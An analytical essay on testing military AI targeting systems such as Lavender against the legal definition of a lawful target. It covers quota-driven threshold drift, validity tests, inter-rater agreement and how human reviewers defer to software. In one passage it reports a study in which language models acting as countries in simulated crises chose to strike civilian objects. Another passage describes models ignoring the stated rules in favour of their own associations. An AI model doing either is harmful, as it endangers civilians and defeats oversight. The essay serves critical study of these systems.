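A source who had worked with the data science team said that the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when they trained the system, applying it to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers. The source did not consider these people militants and warned that training on their communication patterns would lead the model to flag other civilians.

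### A threshold that follows demand

B. said his superiors constantly shouted for more targets. On days when nobody's score was high enough to authorise a strike, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, he said, but the number changed with "where you set the bar" for counting someone as a Hamas operative. When the army set the bar low, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. B. thought it a shame to waste bombs on them, since they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

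Whether the category was too wide depends on who entered it as the threshold fell. The figure of 37,000 alone does not show that it was too wide, because that is about 1.6% of Gaza's population and the IDF puts the number of Hamas militants in the tens of thousands. In the invented example below, each lower band of scores contains a larger share of people who are not members.

| Score | People | Not members | Share wrong in this band | Share wrong if the army flags this band and all higher ones |
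|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 80–89 | 800 | 240 | 30% | 19% |
| 70–79 | 1,700 | 1,020 | 60% | 39% |

If an army wants 100 new names a day and takes the highest scores first, it uses up the top band in ten days, during which 10 names a day are wrong. For the next eight days, 30 a day are wrong, and after that 60. The threshold falls without anyone having to decide to accept more errors, because the daily quota stays the same while the best-supported names run out.

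Something similar reportedly happened with buildings and other sites. The Israeli military ran low on prepared targets early in the war and used Habsora, a tool that suggests such sites, to refill the list quickly, according to the NZ Herald. RUSI judged that the evidence on the military's use of AI in Gaza pointed to speed more than accuracy.

A threshold can change for good reasons. Under Melzer's test, the required certainty varies with the circumstances, so an army under attack might reasonably act on weaker evidence than one with time to choose its targets. A shortage of names is not a good reason to lower the threshold, because it doesn't make anyone on the list more likely to be a fighter or more dangerous.

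The sources also described relatively junior people making these decisions. One said he added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he told +972 Magazine.

The supply of bombs also affected the category. An officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions in case of war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. His timing is hard to reconcile with other parts of the investigation, in which the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war and targeted everyone on them some weeks later.

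B. said he trusted the statistical approach more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because the machine "did it coldly". A fixed model can protect people from an angry analyst's judgment, but it protects them less if officers under pressure can change the threshold.

### What the army denies

In its reply to the Guardian, which published the sources' accounts alongside +972, the IDF denied using AI to identify members of terrorist groups or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about military operatives, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. In a longer public account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF adds that analysts cannot identify someone as a target solely because that person is in the database.

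These statements contradict the sources' claim that Lavender scored people by how likely they were to be militants. Other parts of the two accounts are compatible. A database that is not a list of "confirmed" operatives could still be a list of suspected ones, and the IDF accepts that using the database complements the process of distinguishing operatives from civilians. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

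Colonel Yoav of Unit 8200 said in a lecture that the army had used a predictive system to identify missile squad commanders in 2021. Because he spoke publicly, his account is stronger evidence that the army has used such a system than the anonymous accounts are. But he did not call it Lavender, and +972's sources said Lavender was developed to produce targets in the later war, so he may have been describing an earlier or separate system. He also stressed that people made the final decisions.

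The IDF told the Guardian that its legal policy on who may be attacked had not changed during the war. That could be true even if B.'s account of the thresholds is also true. The written procedure can keep the words "member of an organized armed group" while the people who choose labels and thresholds change who counts as one in practice.

### What was the 10% measured against?

+972 Magazine reported that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged 90% of the results correct, and the army then allowed officers to act on the lists with only brief checks. If the sample contained 300 people, the 95% confidence interval for that figure would be about 86% to 93%.

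The meaning of "correct" is much less clear. The investigation first describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", but later states that the other 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed many people who did not fight.

Suppose Lavender flags 1,000 people. At the reported error rate, 100 of them have no link to Hamas. Suppose also that another 250 (an invented figure) are people such as clerks and civil defence workers, who are affiliated with Hamas but have no continuous combat function. The table shows how many of the 1,000 would be protected from attack under each meaning of "correct", assuming none of the civilians is taking a direct part in hostilities.

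| What the checkers counted as correct | Reported errors | Protected under the Red Cross test |
|---|---|---|
| Any affiliation with Hamas | 100 (10%) | 350 (35%) |
| A combat role in the military wing | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

In the first row, the checkers marked the 250 as successes, so they could accurately report a 10% error rate even though 35% of the people on the list are civilians under the law. In the second row, they would have counted any such people among the 100 errors. The broader US approach would give a figure between 10% and 35% if some of the 250 did jobs that soldiers normally do. If 50 of them did, 300 people, or 30%, would be protected.

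The sources' examples leave it unclear which definition the checkers used. The sources described police and civil defence workers as people whom Lavender flagged by mistake, which suggests that the checkers counted them as errors. But the developers had reportedly labelled some civil defence workers as operatives, and checkers who used the same definition would have counted them as correct. One source found the category vague and asked whether it included someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or someone who had since left.

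A 10% error rate would mean 3,700 wrong names on a list of 37,000 people, if the sample represented the whole list. If the checkers drew the sample when the threshold was high and officers later lowered the threshold, the longer list would probably have a higher error rate. The invented 35% cannot be applied to the real list, because no published source shows how many people on it were affiliated with Hamas but had no combat role.

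### When the law follows the measurement

The legal definition may also change to fit the system. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, predicts that armies will increasingly interpret the law through what their systems can measure. The usual legal standard is what a reasonable commander would decide in good faith, but software needs explicit rules and numbers that somebody has to supply. Vestner expects the standard to shift towards levels of statistical certainty that armies set in advance.

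Vestner expects this to affect how armies identify direct participation in hostilities. He thinks observers can objectively judge two of Melzer's three criteria, the threshold of harm and direct causation. He thinks the third, belligerent nexus, is harder to judge because it depends strongly on a person's perceived intent. Armies may therefore infer participation from someone's movements and contacts, or define in advance which kinds of behaviour count. Vestner compares this with signature strikes.

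In drone footage, civilians blocking a road to cover an insurgent retreat might look much the same as refugees clogging it while fleeing. If an army's predefined behaviour is "civilians obstructing a military convoy", both groups match. The belligerent nexus requirement would still appear in the army's manual, but it would no longer affect the result.

Doubt could also be defined by a numerical threshold. Heller complained that there was no international standard for how certain an attacker must be. Vestner suggests that an army might consider doubt absent when it is 80% certain that a person is not a civilian. He allows the threshold to vary by situation, but not to fall below 50%.

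A percentage is useful only if it measures the right thing. In the example of 1,000 flagged people, if the checkers accepted any affiliation, a person picked at random from the list has a 90% chance of being affiliated with Hamas but only a 65% chance of having a combat function. An army that requires at least an 80% chance would treat that person as a target if affiliation were enough, but not if the definition required a combat function.

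Vestner thinks these definitions will spread to decisions made without AI, because an army finds it simpler to use one set of concepts throughout. Allies who fight together may share them too, which could make the law more determinate. Some governments may resist, since vague rules leave them more freedom. A fixed public standard would improve on what B. described by giving courts and legislators a number they could see and object to.

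Human Rights Watch and others have argued that nobody can turn the rules on targeting into numbers, so people must make the decisions. Even if they are right, Vestner's prediction could come true, because armies might adopt the numbers anyway. His evidence is stronger for other parts of the law than for who is a civilian. US forces, for example, already use software to estimate how many civilians an attack might kill, although a commander decides whether that number is excessive. On civilian status, Vestner describes what the technology could do but gives no example of an army that has adopted a percentage.

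If an army adopted 80% as its threshold, a court could still find that the number was too low or that the army had measured the wrong thing. Even a very accurate system may not establish a person's legal status. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, points out that facial recognition can establish who someone is but not whether the law protects them from attack. If a database lists that person as an "operative", a correct match is not evidence that the label is right.

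## How can a learned category be tested against the legal definition?

An army that set its threshold at 80% would still need to know which category that probability refers to. Accuracy against the training labels cannot show this, because the labels may describe a different category from the legal one. Social scientists have the same problem when they measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class, and they have developed tests for it.

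### Construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapted these tests for computer systems. It uses the term "construct" for something that nobody can observe. A continuous combat function is a construct because an analyst has to infer a lasting role from what a person does.

A measurement should first be reliable, meaning that similar inputs give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, under a system that judged teachers by their students' test results. If a man's threat score jumps from 40 to 90 in a week, either he has just joined the armed group or the score is unreliable. But a reliable model can still misclassify people. If it flags everyone on the group's payroll every week, its results are consistent, but it wrongly flags the clerks.

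Validity therefore needs its own evidence. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven forms of validity and treat it as a matter of degree. The table applies each form to the category "targetable member of an armed group".

| Form of validity | What to check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | The top 100 names include schoolchildren |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | The model counts family ties but has no data on anyone's role |
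| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures already shown to be valid? | Trained investigators clear most of the people it ranks highest |
| Discriminant | Does it avoid measuring something else? | Scores follow employment by the group as closely as they follow fighting |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the model did not use? | Fighters later captured at launch sites had ordinary scores |
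| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded claims about the concept? | Scores stay high after fighters disarm and take civilian jobs |
| Consequential | What does using it do to people? | Reporters stop interviewing commanders for fear of being flagged |

Content validity includes whether a measure combines its ingredients in the way the concept does, which matters a great deal in law. Convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same concept, can mislead when those measures share a flaw. COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest as reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach point out that its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, which would hide the problem with using arrests to measure reoffending. Similarly, if two intelligence services trained models on the same captured payroll, the models would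 agree because they shared the same data.

*Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) examined papers that used language models as measuring instruments, drawn from eight leading journals, and found that researchers mostly check a single aspect of construct validity.

### Writing the legal test as coding rules

A test of a targeting model needs a set of case files with correct legal answers, and the people who supply those answers need written rules. Under the Red Cross reading, the rule for a war against an armed group could be:

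lawful target = F or (H and C and N and T)

F means that the person currently has a continuous combat function. The other letters apply to civilians. H means that an act is likely to reach the threshold of harm, C means that it would cause the harm directly, and N means that it has a belligerent nexus. T means that the person is preparing the act, carrying it out, or travelling to or from it. Anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight is protected regardless of the formula's result.

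Each letter needs its own instructions, with examples of what meets it and what doesn't. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, explain two mistakes a labeller could easily make about C. One is to ask whether the attack could have happened without the person. A financier may be indispensable to an attack without taking a direct part in it, while a lookout at an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. The other is to judge by distance in space or time. Someone who lays a mine directly causes the explosion, however much later it comes.

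Labellers should apply these rules to individuals, not to the name of a group. Wolf notes that armies sometimes declare certain members of an armed group hostile as a class, after which troops may attack anyone they positively identify as belonging to that class. If the class is too broad, a labeller who asks only whether a man belongs to it will repeat the error in every file.

The rules also have to specify which reading of the law they follow, because the Red Cross and the US disagree about people such as the rocket crew's cook. Jacobs and Wallach accept that people can measure a contested concept as long as they state which understanding they are using. Lawyers could label the same files under both readings to show the army how many names on its list depend on the choice.

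Some conduct fits no settled rule. Saito and colleagues discuss a civilian hacker who gives a team of AI agents a general goal and leaves them to plan and carry out the attack. The harm comes through many steps that the hacker did not choose, so the requirement of direct causation seems unmet. Yet they think treating the hacker as an indirect participant conflicts with the purpose of the rule. Labellers should mark such a file "unsettled" and use a separate "cannot tell" label for files with too little evidence. Testers should count both kinds of file separately from the rest, since high scores for them conflict with the rule on doubt.

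For a police stop, the coding rule would require the labeller to list the specific facts the officer knew at the time, the crime those facts suggested, and what connected the facts to the person stopped. If the file gives the labeller nothing to list, it fails the legal test regardless of the model's score.

### Can lawyers agree on the answers?

At least two lawyers should each label every file independently, without seeing the model's scores. A lawyer who knows that the model gave a man a score of 94 may read an ambiguous file as incriminating, and the lawyer's label would partly reflect the score it is meant to test.

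The lawyers also need evidence that the model did not use, such as interviews or captured orders. If they saw only a man's call records, as the model did, they could agree with it because they made the same mistake. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons* (Pita, 2026) describes a similar problem in an experiment by Matz and colleagues. ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were to each other. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the humans' at between 0.21 and 0.35, but each set of ratings correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both ChatGPT and the humans had treated negative words as signs of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

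Suppose two lawyers label 200 files, and each finds that 60 of the people, or 30%, are lawful targets.

| | Second lawyer: target | Second lawyer: protected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer: target | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First lawyer: protected | 15 | 125 | 140 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

They agree on 170 files, or 85%. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, because two people who each marked a random 30% of the files as targets would still agree on many of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

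κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each lawyer had marked only 10% of the files as targets, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.17.

By a common rule of thumb, agreement of 0.64 is "substantial", but that label may be too generous when the judgment could lead to a killing. Of the 75 people whom at least one lawyer marked as lawful targets, both lawyers marked only 45.

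The disagreements also limit what the test can prove. If the law has one right answer for each file, one lawyer must be wrong in each of the 30 disputed files, so their error rates average at least 7.5%. Neither lawyer's labels alone could show that a model is wrong less than 1% of the time. A panel would have to settle the disputed files first and record why the lawyers had disagreed. Better rules can fix a vague instruction, and further investigation may supply a missing fact, but neither will resolve a real dispute about the law.

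Even complete agreement among the lawyers would show only that they apply the rules consistently. Pita makes this point about language models, which can match human labels by relying on words that merely tend to appear alongside a concept.

### Cases that look alike but differ in law

A random sample contains mostly easy cases, in which proxies and legal facts give the same answer. Testers therefore need pairs of people who leave similar traces but have different legal positions. The answers below follow the Red Cross reading and assume that the people on the right have no combat role.

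| Lawful target | Protected from attack | Traces they could share |
|---|---|---|
| Man planting a roadside bomb | Man who assembled it in a workshop | Calls to the same cell, purchases of the same parts |
| Lookout during an ambush | Financier who paid for the weapons | Calls to the commander just before the attack |
| Fighter at home between attacks | Former fighter who has left for good | Old contacts, a quiet daily routine |
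| Civilian blocking a road to cover a retreat | Refugee stuck on the same road | Location, time, slow movement in a crowd |
| Courier carrying attack orders | Reporter collecting a statement | Long journeys, calls to commanders |

The test is whether the model scores the lawful target higher in each pair. Guessing would get half the pairs right. A model that relies on traces shared by both members of a pair will do no better, even if it is highly accurate on ordinary cases.

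Pita describes how sharply performance can fall on such cases. McCoy and colleagues trained language models, including an early one called BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that the models were looking for shared words, so they wrote sentence pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. The models scored below 10% on these pairs, where guessing would score 50% and expert annotators scored 97%. The result shows that a model can pass an ordinary test by relying on a shortcut that a harder test exposes. It does not predict how a current model would do on case files, because these models are old and the task was simple.

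A developer whose model fails the test may want to add the hard cases to its training data. McCoy and colleagues tried this, and according to Pita, the model learned a narrower shortcut instead. Testers should therefore hide their pairs from developers and write new ones for each round of testing.

### Editing one fact at a time

Paired cases still differ in many small ways, so testers can run a cleaner test by changing a single fact in one file and scoring it again. The score should change if the new fact affects the person's legal position, and stay the same if it affects only a proxy. The table uses invented scores for the public works driver from the earlier example, whose file establishes that he carries pump parts.

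| Change to the file | Correct response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low score | 62 | 8 |
| He is taking rockets to a crew that is about to fire | Large rise | 62 | 93 |
| He stops swapping SIM cards | No change | 41 | 8 |
| He writes in a different dialect | No change | 50 | 9 |

Model A responds to his phone habits and dialect but not to the rockets. Model A could still have higher average accuracy than Model B in a region where fighters often swap SIM cards.

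A score should be unaffected by proxies only when the rest of the file settles the legal question. If nobody knows what the driver carries, his phone habits are weak evidence, and a small change in the score would be reasonable. Testers should therefore edit proxies in files that already establish the person's role.

The edited profile must also describe a person who could exist. Someone who stops swapping SIM cards will have fewer phone numbers and a longer call history on each, so changing only one column could create a profile unlike any real one. The model's response to such a profile would reveal little about how it treats real people.

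Many systems do not record the fact that matters most under the legal definition, so testers cannot change it in the input to see whether the output changes. For example, none of the features in the NSA's courier model recorded what a person carried, so the model could not have distinguished someone carrying attack orders from someone carrying family letters. An army can check for this gap by reading the list of features before it runs any test.

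### How many cases are enough?

To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 random cases without an error. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 299 cases would be 0.99 to the power of 299, which is just under 5%. If the testers find one error, they need about 475 cases, and if they find two, about 630.

The 300 cases test the false discovery rate if they are drawn at random from the people flagged, or the false positive rate if they are drawn at random from civilians. A false positive rate of 1% is far too high for a search as large as the NSA's in Pakistan. To confirm a rate below 0.008%, the figure in the agency's slides, testers would need about 37,500 confirmed civilians, none of them wrongly flagged. Lawyers could not review that many files in depth, so it makes more sense for them to check a random sample of the people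 flagged.

The hard cases cannot count towards the 300, because testers chose them for being difficult. Files from a single captured office cannot make up the 300 either, because they may all contain the same mistake. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 papers on tests for language models, warns that weak links between a test and what it is meant to measure lead to poorly supported claims. A targeting test made up of regular soldiers and schoolchildren would have this defect, because a model could get every case right and still be unable to tell a fighter from a clerk.

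### Checking people the model did not flag

Investigators have to sample people the model did not flag to estimate how many fighters it missed. Suppose a model flags 200 of a town's 10,000 residents, and a full investigation finds that 60 of those 200 are fighters. Investigators then check 500 random people from the other 9,800 and find two fighters. That suggests the model missed about 39 fighters and flagged about 60% of the total (its recall). But with only two fighters in the sample, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 missed fighters to 141, which puts recall between 30% and 93%.

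Investigators can learn more from the same effort by checking a larger share of the people just below the threshold, as long as they allow for this when they calculate the total. They should still check some people with very low scores, because these may include a type of fighter that the labels left out.

This kind of sampling requires investigating hundreds of people whom nobody suspects, which the law may not allow in policing. Reviewing records that an agency already holds is less intrusive than starting new surveillance, but Germany's constitutional court has ruled that combining existing records also interferes with people's rights.

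A test result is valid only until the system or its surroundings change. An army should decide in advance which events require a new test, because commanders who need more targets have a reason to delay testing. These events should include new training labels, a lower threshold, a wider operating definition, use in a new region, and a large shift in the input data, such as one caused by mass displacement. Regular checks of random samples can also show when a new test is needed. Suppose the last full test found that 10% of the people flagged were civilians. If that rate still held, a new random sample of 50 flagged people would contain ten or more civilians only about 2% of the time. If a sample does contain that many, the army should stop using the list until it has retested the model.

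### One score or several?

A single score does not show which part of the legal test a person fails. An alternative is to train a separate model for each element and combine the results using the legal formula. For example, if a refugee's car is blocking a military convoy, the three models might estimate a 95% probability that the threshold of harm is met, 90% for direct causation and 10% for belligerent nexus. All three elements must be present, so the probability that he is taking a direct part in hostilities cannot exceed 10%. A points system that averaged the three would give him 65.

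A person can also score high on every element of the legal definition and still fall below the threshold for meeting all of them. If each of three elements has a 90% probability, the probability that all three are present is between 70% and 90%, depending on how the elements are related. An army with an 80% threshold could not tell from these figures alone whether the person was above it.

Pita proposes a similar method, grain calibration, for classifying text. It breaks a concept into yes-or-no questions, requires a quotation from the text to support each answer, and combines the answers by a stated rule. If the result is wrong, a reviewer can see which question caused the error. Pita outlines the method but leaves a full demonstration to a later paper.

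For concepts that are either present or absent, Pita suggests logistic regression, which weights each answer and adds up the results. In targeting, strong evidence of harm can then make up for missing evidence of nexus, which the law does not allow. His method permits other rules where a concept's definition requires them, as the legal definition does here.

Separate models also need separate labels, which can have the same faults as a single label. A model for belligerent nexus that has only location data will probably learn to identify people who live near the front. Separate scores make such an error easier to find but do not prevent it.

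### Language models that read the legal text

A language model can instead read a case file together with the legal rules and answer each question in words. Such models can classify text very well. In a study that Pita cites, GPT-4 identified people's political affiliation with 93% accuracy, better than expert coders.

The wording of a prompt can change what a model measures. Pita compares studies in which models labelled online comments by the moral concerns they expressed, such as respect for authority. When researchers asked GPT-4 about each concern separately, it found only about 15% of the comments that people had labelled "authority". When other researchers showed it all the concerns at once, it applied the label far too often, and people agreed with only 13% to 19% of its choices. An army could make a classifier flag many more people by rearranging the prompt, without retraining the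 model or changing the threshold.

Errors can also vary with people's identity. Ashwin and colleagues had four language models label 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 categories. Pita reports that in ten of the categories, the errors varied with the interviewee's characteristics. A smaller model trained on experts' labels for these interviews had errors that varied this way in only one category. Newer language models may do better, but this is a reason to compare error rates between groups before trusting an average error rate.

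Giving a model the legal text also doesn't prove that it applies the text. Min and colleagues, whose work Pita also describes, replaced the answers in a prompt's worked examples with random ones, and performance fell by 5% at most. The models were mostly relying on what they already associated with the task. Testers could check for this by changing one rule, from the Red Cross reading to the US one. The answers about cooks and recruiters should change, while the answers about refugees and the public works driver should not. If none of the answers change, the model is using its own idea of a militant.

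A model might correctly label a target as civilian in a written test and still recommend attacking it when its instructions emphasise winning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 by having them act as countries in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The experiment measured which objects the models chose to attack and did not test whether they could recognise a civilian. Newer models have since replaced all three.

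### Can researchers see which concept a model uses?

Interpretability researchers try to answer this question by examining a model's internal workings. In one method, probing, they train a simple classifier to detect a concept from the numbers inside the model as it processes a text. In another, they change those numbers and see whether the output changes. Pita cites a recent synthesis of such studies, which found that language models represent distinct concepts and abstract roles, such as who did what to whom. A model may therefore represent something like "person who carries out attacks".

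A model can represent a concept without using it. A probe might find that a model represents a man's combat role, even though the score depends on his contacts. Altering the representation is a stronger test, because if the score does not change, the model is probably not relying on it. But researchers need labelled examples to find the representation. If they use the captured payroll as labels, they will find the model's representation of "on the payroll" and may mistake it for "fighter". Researchers therefore need the lawyers' labels for interpretability methods as much as for any other test.

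Asking a model to explain its answer is easier but less reliable. Pita notes that a written chain of reasoning gives grounds for an answer but doesn't show that the model used them to reach it. In research on abstract puzzles, models that gave correct answers often stated rules other than the ones the puzzles were designed to test. An explanation is more useful for revealing a bad reason than for confirming a good one. If a model writes that a man is a target because his brother is a fighter, a reviewer can reject the result at once.

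For simpler classifiers, inspection can go further, since analysts can list every feature and estimate how much each one affects the score.

### Do weapons reviews require any of this?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The tests described here could obviously be part of such a review, but the treaty does not define the quoted terms, and it is unclear whether decision support systems need a review. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, report that states and experts have not systematically addressed the question.

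Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a system like Lavender needs a legal review. He defines a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. This includes software that helps analysts identify enemy fighters, even if people make the final decision, but not software that maps terrain. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC likewise says that states should review AI systems used in military decisions if those systems affect how forces use weapons.

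The United States and Israel, the countries behind the best-known systems, have not joined the Protocol and so have not accepted this duty. Both conduct reviews, but the United States does so as a matter of policy and, according to Buchan, reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A targeting database might therefore escape review. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but a 2019 count found fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews, so few parties appear to comply. Reviews are also usually secret, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough they are.

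Buchan warns reviewers against relying on good test results alone. A system may distinguish civilians from combatants very well in trials, but if nobody can explain why, its success may be "more luck than judgement". Paired cases and single-fact edits would partly address this concern, because they can show which facts the result depends on even when the model's internal workings are obscure. If developers cannot satisfy the reviewers, Buchan suggests limiting the system to stable environments or direct human control, and banning its use if those limits are not enough.

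Governments also differ on when to repeat a review. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their working lives, and British guidance calls for a further review after any change in use or capability. Buchan would require one only after a material change. He would count letting defensive software attack enemy networks as material, but not making a drone lighter to save fuel. Retraining a model on a wider definition of "operative" should count as well, because it changes whom the system proposes for attack. Lowering the threshold also changes whom it proposes, though an army could describe this as an ordinary adjustment. GCSP's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks for guidance in reviews of cyber weapons, which can also change over time.

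A review approves a system, not an attack, so commanders would still have to verify each target.

### What if there is no right answer to test against?

Critics object that no set of labelled files can capture the judgement about a particular situation that the law of war requires. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians will decline as states "treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment". Blanchard and Bruun similarly question whether relying on probabilities weakens duties that depend on context. Drinkall, who built a test for military models, does not claim to measure them against objectively correct answers, because decisions in war rarely have a single right answer.

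The objection is strongest for proportionality, where a commander weighs expected civilian deaths against military advantage. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) focuses mainly on these decisions and argues that relying too heavily on computer models could displace the qualitative judgement they need. Whether someone belongs to a rocket crew is a more factual question, but it too requires judgement when the evidence is incomplete.

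Testers can still show that a model is wrong if they leave out the disputed cases. Lawyers may disagree about the cook and the bomb-maker, but nobody thinks a refugee becomes a lawful target by getting stuck on a road. A model has not learned the legal category under any reading if it scores her as highly as the people blocking the road on purpose, or if it gives the public works driver the same score whether he carries rockets or pump parts.

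Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. A model that handles 300 clear cases correctly may fail on a kind of case nobody thought to include, and an army may be tempted to treat the pass as permission to check less. The critics are right about that danger. But their objection that the legal category has no right answers to test against also applies to anyone who defends a system by quoting its accuracy. If there are no right answers, it makes no sense to say that a model identifies lawful targets correctly 90% of the time.

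## Do human review and casualty records catch the errors?

Armies commonly defend targeting software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. That defense holds only if the person applies the legal test to each name and catches most of the model's mistakes. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Mistakes that reviewers miss could still be discovered after an attack, but only if someone identifies the dead.

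### Measuring a reviewer

A reviewer's detection rate, d, is the share of wrongly flagged people whom the reviewer rejects. Let w be the share of correctly flagged people whom the reviewer rejects by mistake. Suppose a model flags 1,000 people, 100 of whom are civilians the army may not attack. After review:

false discovery rate = 100 × (1 − d) / (100 × (1 − d) + 900 × (1 − w))

| Reviewer | d | w | People left on the list | Civilians left | False discovery rate |
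|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Rejects half the files at random | 50% | 50% | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Catches half the errors | 50% | 5% | 905 | 50 | 5.5% |
| Catches nearly all the errors | 90% | 5% | 865 | 10 | 1.2% |

A reviewer who rejects 500 names at random leaves a list as inaccurate as before. A high rejection rate therefore shows that reviewers don't approve everything, but it doesn't show that they can tell civilians from fighters. The same caution applies to the EU officials who rejected at least five in six automated passenger matches.

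The detection rate also depends on what the reviewer is asked to check. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 people flagged had no link to Hamas, and another 250 were civilians who worked for it. A reviewer who is asked "is he affiliated with Hamas?" and always answers correctly removes the 100 and leaves the 250. Under the legal definition, that reviewer catches only 29% of the errors, and 28% of the people still on the list are civilians.

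### The 20-second check

Anonymous sources told +972 Magazine that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name from Lavender before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was male. According to Wolf's summary of the report, officers assumed the system had made a mistake if it proposed a woman, because the army knew of no female operatives.

If 98 of the 100 wrongly flagged people are men, checking that the target is male removes only two of them, a detection rate of 2%. The false discovery rate falls from 10% to 9.8%. The check would catch half the errors if half the wrongly flagged people were women, but a model trained on male militants will probably flag few women. Spending 20 minutes on the check would not help, because nearly all the wrongly flagged people would still be men.

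The army disputes the sources' account of Lavender, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also doubt it in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Citing a Washington Post investigation, they write in a footnote that early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If so, the commanders who set those levels influenced the errors more than the officers who checked the names.

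Wolf notes that giving reviewers more time means the same staff can process fewer targets. Twenty officers working ten-hour days could check 37,000 names in about a day at 20 seconds per name, but would need about three months at half an hour per name.

### Do people defer to the software?

Automation bias is relying on software more than its accuracy justifies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for it by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser presented as an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the person could change theirs. The advice was wrong about half the time.

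People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving its advice. The rate was 25% among people with some background in AI and 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore increase reliance on it, although these figures include changes to right answers as well as wrong ones.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

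The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which is probably too high. It counted 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 44%). The 45% figure therefore seems to include cadets who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

The cadets chose an answer before they saw the advice, and in the easier rounds they could check it against the picture. Someone reviewing a target list sees the model's answer first and may have no independent evidence, so the 8.3% doesn't imply that target reviewers would detect more than 90% of errors. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test, in which people had to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty. Participants reversed their judgements when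 a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random.

Reviewers may also become less alert when a system is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, found a similar pattern. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small. Participants were also often very confident after missing a defect. On a list that is 90% correct, a reviewer would usually see several correct names between errors.

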